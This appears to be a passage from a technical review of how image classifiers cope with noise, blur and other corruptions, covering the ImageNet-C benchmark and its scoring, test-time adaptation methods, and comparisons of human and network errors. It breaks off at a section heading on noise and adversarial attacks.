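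Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 learned to cope with blur in its later layers. They compared which units were active for sharp and blurred versions of one picture. In the original network, the two patterns differed at all five depths they examined. After training on the mix, the patterns still differed in the early layers but nearly matched in the last ones. The early differences seem to conflict with the slight changes that Dodge and Karam described, but a count of active units can change a lot even when the responses barely change in strength. Like Dodge and Karam, they showed this for a single picture.

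### Noise and Google's Cloud Vision service

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial service that labels pictures, finds faces and reads text. On 7 April 2017 they submitted pictures through the service's website. They applied salt-and-pepper noise to 5% of the colour values and raised this share in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. For 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% on average and never more than 35%. The service labelled a noisy picture of a teapot "biology" and one of an aeroplane "bird". In 40 portraits, it stopped finding the face at 23.8% on average.

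These changes were easy to see. Noise of 14.25% alters at least one of the three colour values in about 37% of the pixels. Hosseini and colleagues considered the objects still easy to recognise but, like Dodge and Karam, had no measurements from viewers. They called their procedure an attack because someone could use it to get a banned picture past a filter. But the noise was random, and only its strength depended on the service's output, so it is much closer to a corruption than to the calculated changes of 2013.

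The remedy was simple. After a standard noise filter had smoothed the pictures, the service gave mostly the same labels as for the originals.

Others have retested parts of the service. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, found that Google's service still mislabeled nearly all of 100 cat photographs when they added enough noise. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested face detection in May 2021. Google's system handled noise better than Amazon's and Microsoft's, possibly because it cleaned up pictures first, but it still made errors. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list an update to the labeling model in June 2017, less than three months after the original test, and new models in December 2020 and August 2024. The 2017 figures therefore describe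 a model that Google soon replaced, and both retests predate the 2024 model.

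## ImageNet-C: turning the failures into a standard test

The tests of 2016 and 2017 showed that blur and noise harm network performance, but their results are hard to compare because each team chose its own photographs, kinds of damage and range of strengths. A team with a new method could also choose conditions that suited it. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to prevent this by fixing the test in advance. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of damaged copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are not used for training.

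### Fifteen corruptions and one rule

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Noise and blur account for seven of them.

| Corruption | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Grain in low light |
| Shot noise | Random variation in the light itself, which arrives in separate particles |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors that set scattered colour values to an extreme |
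| Defocus blur | A lens that is out of focus |
| Glass blur | A view through a frosted window |
| Motion blur | A camera that moves quickly |
| Zoom blur | A camera that moves quickly towards the object |

The weather family contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital family contains contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic distortion that stretches small regions. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied each corruption between photographs, so no two photographs have the same fog.

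Networks may train on any ordinary pictures and on some other distortions, but not on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning methods, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation.

Nobody enforces the rule, and its limits are unclear. It permits training on uniform noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained on Gaussian noise itself and beat almost all earlier methods on the benchmark, though researchers disagreed about how well such training carries over to other corruptions. The rule also does little to restrict models trained on billions of web images, which may include many blurred and grainy ones.

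### How the scoring works

Let E(s, c) be a network's top-1 error under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the error of AlexNet on the same pictures. The corruption error adds up each network's errors over the five severities and divides one sum by the other:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c)

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

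A network with few errors on clean pictures starts with an advantage on this measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which counts only the errors that corruption adds:

Relative CE(c) = Σ (E(s, c) − E(clean)) / Σ (A(s, c) − A(clean))

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

The two measures can differ, as they do for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80% for this noise, so its average error must be about 0.80 times AlexNet's 88.6%, or 70.9%.

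| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error under Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Error added by the noise | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |
| Corruption error | 100% | 80% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 104% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy photographs, but only because it was already more accurate on clean ones. Noise lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers AlexNet's. Defocus blur gives nearly the same result, raising each network's error by about 38 points.

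Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the pictures with changed brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, so a point of error under brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a point under impulse noise. The average also counts frost and defocus once each, regardless of how likely each is for a given camera. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) keeps both formulas but allows baselines other than AlexNet. It uses a language model to pick corruptions that suit the application, such as clouds for satellite pictures.

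### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks that had trained only on clean photographs.

| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

The mCE fell steadily as networks improved, but the relative mCE ended slightly higher than it started. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted pictures came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness "in itself" had barely changed.

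That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points, which favours weak networks because they have less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.4%, so it keeps a fifth of its correct answers. ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 29% and keeps almost two fifths. By this measure, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. The averages also hide differences between corruptions. ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy than AlexNet when brightness changes (a relative error of 62%) but more under glass blur (126%).

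Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a large network related to ResNet-50, reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%, although its error on clean photographs was only about three percentage points lower than ResNet-50's.

Testing many corruptions at once also showed that a remedy that would have looked good on noise alone can make a network worse overall. In 2017, a simple noise filter had restored most of the Google service's labels. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoiser in front of ResNet-50, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They thought the denoiser probably removed fine detail even from pictures without noise, and that this slight blurring raised the error more than the denoising lowered it.

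### The compressed files

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that they saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. The networks of 2016 had tolerated moderate JPEG compression well, but Ford and colleagues found that the compression sharply reduced the accuracy of an Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. They had trained it on photographs with Gaussian noise of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise, the network got 57% of the images right when they added the noise in memory and passed the images straight to it, but 10% when they used the released files.

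People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52% confidence.

An ordinary Inception v3 was much less sensitive to the compression. The table gives accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Network | Noise added in memory | Released files |
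|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean photographs | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained on noisy photographs | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise improves accuracy on noisy images by 27 points in memory but by less than 4 on the files, so a researcher who had only the files would conclude that it hardly helps against noise. The files can also understate the harm that noise training does. Under the strongest fog, it lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% in memory, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the files.

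A score on the released files therefore measures performance under corruption followed by compression, and two results are comparable only if both used the same version of the images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats most corruptions as two separate tests, one using images corrupted in memory and the other using images saved to disk. CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart for small photographs, avoids this problem because its files are uncompressed. But most cameras and websites compress pictures too, so noise followed by JPEG is probably closer to everyday photographs than noise alone.

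The result means that the 57% measured a narrow skill. The network had trained on noise in which each pixel's error was independent of its neighbours'. JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail in blocks of pixels, which makes neighbouring errors depend on one another. The network had probably learned to cancel out the first kind of noise but not the second. The compression also doesn't fit neatly into the usual contrast between attacks and corruptions, because it was nearly invisible, as attacks are, but nobody had chosen it to fool this network.

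### Recomputing the normalisation

In the standard test, a network classifies each picture separately, with no information about the damage. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that this is often too strict. A hospital scanner or a car in a sandstorm produces many pictures with the same defect, and a network could adjust to that defect without labels for the pictures, which is called test-time adaptation.

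Their method changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which most convolutional networks of the time had. These layers subtract the mean of each filter's responses and divide by their standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. During training, they compute both statistics from the current batch of images. Afterwards, they use fixed values from the training images.

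Suppose a filter's responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and noise raises the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2. Normalizing a typical noisy response of 5 with the stored statistics gives (5 − 2) / 1 = 3, a value that would be rare on clean photographs. Using statistics recomputed on the noisy photographs gives (5 − 5) / 2 = 0, which is ordinary. Recomputing the statistics requires no labels and doesn't change the network's learned weights.

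A mean from a handful of pictures is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored one:

mean = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N is the number of pictures the stored mean counts for. The same weights apply to the variance. With N = 16 and one new picture, the new statistics get a weight of only 1/17.

| Pictures used to adapt ResNet-50 | mCE |
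|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 65.0% |
| All 50,000 | 62.2% |

The final score equals that of the much larger ResNeXt-101 without adaptation. 32 pictures are enough for most of the gain, and all 25 networks that Schneider and colleagues took from a standard software library improved, typically by about ten points. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found the same effect at about the same time and reached an mCE of 60.28%. They also recorded values inside a network and found that corruption pushed many of them outside their training range. Recomputing the statistics brought them back.

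Networks fail on corrupted pictures partly because later layers receive useful features at the wrong strength, even though those features are still present. Schneider and colleagues attribute most of the loss in accuracy to shifted means and variances, partly because the size of the shift predicts the error well. The share appears smaller in their own results. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean photographs correctly and 39.2% of corrupted ones, and full adaptation raises the second figure to 50.7%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Shift and error would also be correlated if stronger corruption simply increased both.

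Batch normalisation itself doesn't cause the failures. Versions of ResNet-50 without it had an mCE of about 72%, better than the ordinary network but much worse than the adapted one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that corruption also shifts the internal values of those networks, but in places where the shifts are harder to correct.

The method fails when the new statistics don't describe the picture being classified. Without the stored values, it needs about eight pictures just to match the unadapted network. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, since an average over foggy, noisy and blurred pictures doesn't describe any of them well. Adaptation brought no gain on clean photographs, which have no shift to correct. Networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures did not benefit either, and the largest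 got slightly worse, with its mCE rising from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues likewise report mixed results after pre-training, and weaker ones on more natural kinds of shift.

The adapted score is a fair estimate of how a network will perform on a camera with a dirty lens, but the original score is more accurate for single photographs that strangers upload to a website.

### Adaptation since 2020

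Later methods also change some of the weights. TENT, from 2021, recomputes the statistics and then adjusts each normalisation layer's scale and offset to lower the entropy of the network's answers. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes and low when it concentrates it on one, so TENT pushes the network towards confident answers. *ZeroSiam* (2025) explains that a network can lower its entropy without becoming more accurate, either by inflating all its scores or by drifting towards the same answer for every picture, which is known as collapse.

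Under easy conditions, adaptation brings large but uneven gains. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using batches of 200 pictures with the same damage. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average and TENT raised it by 13.3, but the difference between them is too small to be sure of. With recomputed statistics alone, accuracy rose by 26 points under noise and 14 under blur, but by less than 5 under weather. Adaptation lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations, mostly mild changes such as slight fog or slight defocus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. Leaving adaptation switched on would therefore slightly reduce accuracy on good pictures.

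Real image streams rarely come in shuffled batches that share one corruption. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes the usual distinction between this "mild" setting and a "wild" one, where corruptions are mixed, classes arrive unevenly or pictures come one at a time. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identifies batch normalisation, which the 2020 method depends on, as a crucial obstacle in wild settings. Networks that normalise each picture on its own are more stable, but they still fail in many cases.

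Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, measured how often that happens. They gave a ResNet-50 of this more stable kind the foggy images of ImageNet-C at severity 5, one at a time, in 100 runs with different random orders. Three methods published between 2024 and 2026 fell below 5% accuracy in 66%, 33% and 62% of the runs. The same method may do well in one run and collapse in the next, so an average over a few runs can easily miss these failures.

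Accuracy was lower still when Hwang and colleagues ran through all 15 corruptions without resetting the network. TENT's average fell from 24.1% to 1.3%, and that of the best earlier method fell from 38.2% to 27.3%. Guha Majumdar and Saha had seen no collapse over a stream of 256 batches, but they used small photographs in ten classes and far more than one picture per update. With one picture per update, TENT averaged only 15.7% in Hwang and colleagues' long test on CIFAR-10-C, where guessing would get 10%.

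Hwang and colleagues' own method adapts the network without aiming to make it more confident. Before any test picture arrives, it calculates from the trained classifier where the internal features of each class should lie. It then updates the network only on pictures whose features already fall near the calculated position for their predicted class. It also stores one picture per class, and restores the original network if more than a quarter of these receive the same label. The method never collapsed in the fog runs and averaged 49.6% over the 15 corruptions with resets, but dropped to 40.8% without resets. *MixTTA* (2026) also reports gains with single pictures and with mixed corruptions, so some of the failures of 2020 can now be overcome.

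Adaptation also takes time, which most tests ignore by holding the next picture until the method is ready. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under hard deadlines, penalties for delay and limited computing budgets. The method that won most often without time limits lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. When a camera doesn't wait, a method so slow that it misses half the pictures has to be twice as accurate on the rest as an unadapted network to match its overall accuracy.

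Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial corruptions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls this a main limit on current knowledge, because real conditions can drift slowly, change abruptly or recur, as day and night do. Most evaluations also cover tens of shifts at most, while a system used for years could encounter thousands.

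## People and networks on the same degraded images

The photograph tests of 2016 and 2017 relied on the untested assumption that people could still recognise the damaged pictures. Dodge and Karam (2017) tested it in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* by asking 15 people, recruited online, to tell apart ten breeds of dog under blur and Gaussian noise. In preliminary trials, people still did well at noise of 100 brightness levels, which supports Dodge and Karam's assumption the year before that people could cope with noise of 90. The main test therefore went up to 200.

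People classified 92.9% of clean photographs correctly, about the same as the networks. Under blur and noise, they were far more accurate than VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and they stayed ahead even after the networks had trained further on images degraded in the same way. At the strongest settings, the networks without that extra training sorted most pictures into one or two breeds. But the conditions favored the people, who could look at a picture for as long as they liked and call up sample photographs of each breed, while the networks had only 25 photographs per breed for their extra training.

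### Sixteen categories and a fifth of a second

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, set up a stricter comparison. Most people would call a German shepherd a dog, so the researchers grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair, bottle and knife. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks in the test only pass information forwards, so the researchers used the short display and the noise pattern to limit, as far as an experiment can, the feedback from later to earlier visual areas in the brain.

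People gave 82,880 answers across twelve experiments, one for each kind of distortion. Most experiments had five or six participants. The networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary photographs.

| Distortion | What it does | People compared with the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, opponent colours | Removes or swaps the colours | About equal |
| Low contrast | Moves all pixels towards grey | Slightly ahead |
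| Power equalisation | Gives all pictures the same balance of coarse and fine detail | Slightly ahead |
| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture | Slightly ahead |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random number to each pixel, with every value in a range equally likely | Well ahead |
| Low-pass filter | Blurs the picture | Well ahead |
| High-pass filter | Removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail | Well ahead |
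| Rotation | Turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Well ahead |
| Eidolon (three versions) | Shifts small parts of the picture out of place | Well ahead |

People had a large advantage over networks on blur and noise, the two distortions that had lowered networks' accuracy most in 2016. Before adding the uniform noise, the researchers converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%, which made the task harder than noise alone would have.

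As the images got worse, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks increasingly gave the same few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image. Under phase noise, it answered "dog" and "bird" disproportionately often.

Geirhos and colleagues measured this drift as the entropy of an observer's answers, which is four bits when the answers are spread evenly over the 16 categories and falls towards zero as the observer favours fewer of them. An observer who says "bottle" half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the other 15 categories scores about 2.95 bits.

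The networks' preference for dogs may come partly from the scoring. The researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in a category, which favours dogs because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds. It has only a few kinds of bottle, so the scoring explains little of the drift towards answering "bottle". The researchers also considered flattening a network's probabilities and drawing its answer at random from them. This spreads the answers more evenly across categories, but accuracy drops sharply.

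People have experience with rain, snow and dim light, but not with phase noise or eidolon distortions. Geirhos and colleagues took the human scores as proof that a visual system can handle distortions it has never seen. They give the example of someone at a carnival who sees a shower of confetti for the first time and still recognises what is behind it.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

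To see whether training could close the gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories, using about a fifth as many photographs as ImageNet's full training set. They trained each network on a single distortion, at the same range of strengths as in the test.

Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the design and training method were good enough to handle these distortions, as Vasiljevic and colleagues had already suggested for blur. In Dodge and Karam's study people stayed ahead, but here the networks had far more training pictures and the people had far less time.

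The specialised networks did badly on almost everything else. Training on one distortion helped a little with a few others and sometimes made performance worse. Most strikingly, a network trained on either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise was close to chance on the other. The researchers had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about equally well on both.

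Training on a wider variety of distortions didn't solve the problem. Two more networks were trained on every distortion in this experiment except one, either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in their training, so a single network can learn to handle many distortions. On the noise left out of training, they got only 11% to 14% right. Guessing would get 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

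A third set of networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion. They did better than the specialised networks, even on a few distortions they hadn't seen, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network that trained on uniform noise alone for just as long improved too, so the second distortion may have contributed little. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that data augmentation with distortions may not be enough, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

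### Noise training that does carry over

Rusak and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2020. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal. A standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 128 brightness levels, worked best.

This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (76.1% before and 75.9% after). Three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are themselves noise, which inflates the overall gain. Without those three, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The researchers compared noise strengths on ImageNet-C itself, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new corruptions.

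| Corruption | Accuracy before noise training | Accuracy after noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

The result for impulse noise contradicts the 2018 findings most directly. Accuracy more than doubled even though the network had never trained on this colour version of salt-and-pepper noise.

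Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on five weaker noise strengths, the same ones ImageNet-C uses. It did better on the benchmark's Gaussian noise (67%) but worse on the corruptions other than noise (45.2%).

### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a rule that predicts when augmentation helps. They noticed that networks trained on pictures made by overlaying several shifted copies of an image did well on motion blur, although they hadn't been trained on blur. The overlaid copies look much like motion blur, so excluding the test corruptions from training, as the rules of ImageNet-C require, doesn't exclude everything that resembles them.

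To measure resemblance, they ran pictures through a network trained without special augmentation and recorded the values in its last layer before the answer. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it makes to those values:

effect(t) = average over pictures x of [values(t(x)) − values(x)]

They then drew 100,000 random examples of an augmentation and found the one whose effect came closest to the average effect of the corruption. The distance between the two is the "minimal sample distance". They used the closest example rather than the average one because of a test in which they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it, so a few examples similar to the corruption are enough, even if most are unlike it.

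The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the ranking by distance matched the ranking by error fairly well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 is a perfect match). Brightness was an exception.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the strength of the new corruptions so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one.

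| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned choice of transformations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix (several altered copies overlaid) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
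| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Every method lost some of its advantage on the new set, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Broader mixtures such as AugMix kept more, perhaps because a wider range of training pictures is more likely to include something close to an unexpected corruption. Five networks that were robust mainly because of their design or more data showed no consistent loss, so the new set wasn't simply harder.

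### Why the results differ

The "learned noise" in the table refines Gaussian noise training: a small second network learns which noise harms the classifier most, and the classifier trains on that noise. Rusak and colleagues found that this method carried over well, and it also helped overall on the ten new corruptions. But one of the ten, a pattern of scattered dark pixels, accounts for 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained. Error rose on six of the others, including checkerboards, where it went from 49.4% to 56.9%. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent, since the method carries over to many corruptions in ImageNet-C but to few of those that look different.

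Similarity also helps explain the pattern within ImageNet-C. Noise training helped more with glass blur than with the other blurs, and Mintun and colleagues point out that glass blur acts more like noise because it randomly swaps neighbouring pixels. The gain on defocus blur is harder to explain this way, and the experiments on image frequencies are a better guide to it.

Training on one noise was useless for another in 2018, and similarity doesn't explain why. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to the 2018 experiment using "vastly higher noise severities" than theirs. Their own noise was fairly strong, but the 2018 experiment added uniform noise to low-contrast grey pictures and replaced up to 95% of the pixels with salt-and-pepper noise. Also, only about one in eight training pictures was free of noise in 2018, compared with half in 2020. Finally, the 2018 networks were trained from scratch.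 Rusak and colleagues tried this too, and it gave worse results than further training of a network that had already learned the categories. A network that has to learn categories from pictures with one kind of heavy noise probably learns to remove exactly that noise, while a network already trained on the categories has less need to.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may still misclassify different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, which adapts Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement from the social sciences.

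Suppose two observers see the same pictures and get shares p₁ and p₂ of them right. If their errors were unrelated, chance alone would make both right on p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected overlap is the sum:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed overlap is the share of pictures on which both were actually right or both wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

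κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the table, two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right, so the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 72 | 12 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, but the errors range from no overlap to complete overlap. The correction for chance matters most for accurate observers, because two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never miss the same one. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a bottle count as the same error.

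Geirhos and colleagues applied it to 16 standard networks and to people who had seen the same pictures. One set combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, the consistency between two people averaged 0.331, and between ResNet-50 and a person only 0.068. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the errors any more human. Networks agreed closely with one another, however. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual areas of the brain, had a consistency of 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. (This time the researchers averaged the probabilities within each category instead of adding them up, which removes the advantage of dogs.)

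### Larger models in 2021

The human answers from 2018 could not be used to measure consistency on blur and noise, because different viewers had seen different pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) therefore repeated the twelve experiments, showing the same pictures to several people. It also added five more sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and outlines. In all, 90 people gave 85,120 answers, again after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds.

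The study compared people's answers with those of 52 models. The best models now matched or beat people on most image sets, and the amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did much better than those trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall.

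Models had overtaken people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, where people had been well ahead three years earlier. People still led on the other five, including blur. They might have done better on all the sets if the images had been shown for longer. Some models' training data may also have included similar pictures from the web, though the researchers thought this likelier for greyscale or low contrast than for the stranger distortions. Later projects, such as the LAION-C benchmark, created harder distortions for such models and ran new human trials.

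Three versions of SimCLR, which learns from pictures without labels, did unusually well on uniform noise. Their training pictures had been augmented with random cropping, colour changes and Gaussian blur, but not with noise. The advantage disappeared when they were compared with networks trained on labelled pictures with the same augmentation, so it came from the augmentation rather than from learning without labels.

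On blurred images and the other four sets where people outperformed the models, more accurate models made errors that coincided more with people's. On uniform noise and the 11 remaining sets, more accurate models made errors that were no closer to people's. A good score under noise is therefore hard to interpret, because a model can beat people there while failing on images that people find easy.

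CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, came closest to people in error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues looked for the reason, and the effect seems to come from combining CLIP's training method with its vision transformer. A ResNet-50 trained with the same method did very poorly on the distorted pictures. More data probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Noisy Student had almost as much and scored poorly on consistency. Better labels don't explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's own labels for ImageNet was no more robust than usual.

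It is still uncertain why most networks make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in those pictures but not elsewhere. If so, two different networks trained on one set of pictures should agree more than two identical networks trained on different sets, and the researchers found evidence that they do.

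### Do machines fail as people do? Evidence from 2026

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 answers after noticing a flaw in the averages. A given width of blur may be much harder or easier than a given loss of contrast, and some settings are so strong that nobody can name the object. People only guess on those pictures, so their errors don't agree with anyone's, and including them in an average gives no information about how anyone sees.

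To fix this, the researchers ranked all the settings by how much they lowered human accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They then subtracted the undistorted average from the distorted one and divided the result by the spread of the undistorted scores. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and that spread is 0.5, this gives about −3.6. The settings fell into four groups, from almost undistorted to unreadable, and the researchers left out the unreadable group when they compared models with people.

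Which models resembled people depended on how hard the pictures were. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard pictures, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and uniform noise. Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, resembled people most consistently, especially under strong blur. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

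Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalyzed the 2018 data to test whether confusions run more in one direction than the other. If an observer mistakes 10% of cats for dogs but only 4% of dogs for cats, that pair of categories has a gap of 0.06. People had such gaps in 71% of all pairs and networks in 54%, but the networks' average gap was more than three times as large (0.141 versus 0.042).

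This quantifies the drift to "bottle" and also shows that the networks' most common wrong answer changed from one distortion to the next much more than people's did.

Training on distortions didn't make the networks' errors human-like either. Networks trained on a single distortion had an average gap of 0.030, smaller than people's, but had gaps in only 50% of pairs. Their higher accuracy may explain some of the pairs without gaps, since a pair of categories that a network never confuses has no gap. But the 15 newer models that Caglar and colleagues tested, including CLIP and others that rank as the most human-like by error consistency, had the same few, strong confusions as the older networks.

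The pattern also appeared outside the 16 categories. On ImageNet-C, where three networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, their errors were concentrated on the equivalent of about 4 to 24 labels. A simulation that spread the same number of errors more evenly gave about 46. No one has comparable human answers for so many labels, so the contrast with people is established only for the 16 everyday categories.

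## What errors under noise imply about attacks

Random noise and a deliberate attack can push the same picture into the same error set, so a network's mistakes under noise partly indicate how easily an attacker could fool it. For Gaussian noise, the connection is precise enough to use in calculations if the decision boundary near the picture is roughly flat. All distances below are L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

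### Why random noise has to be so much larger

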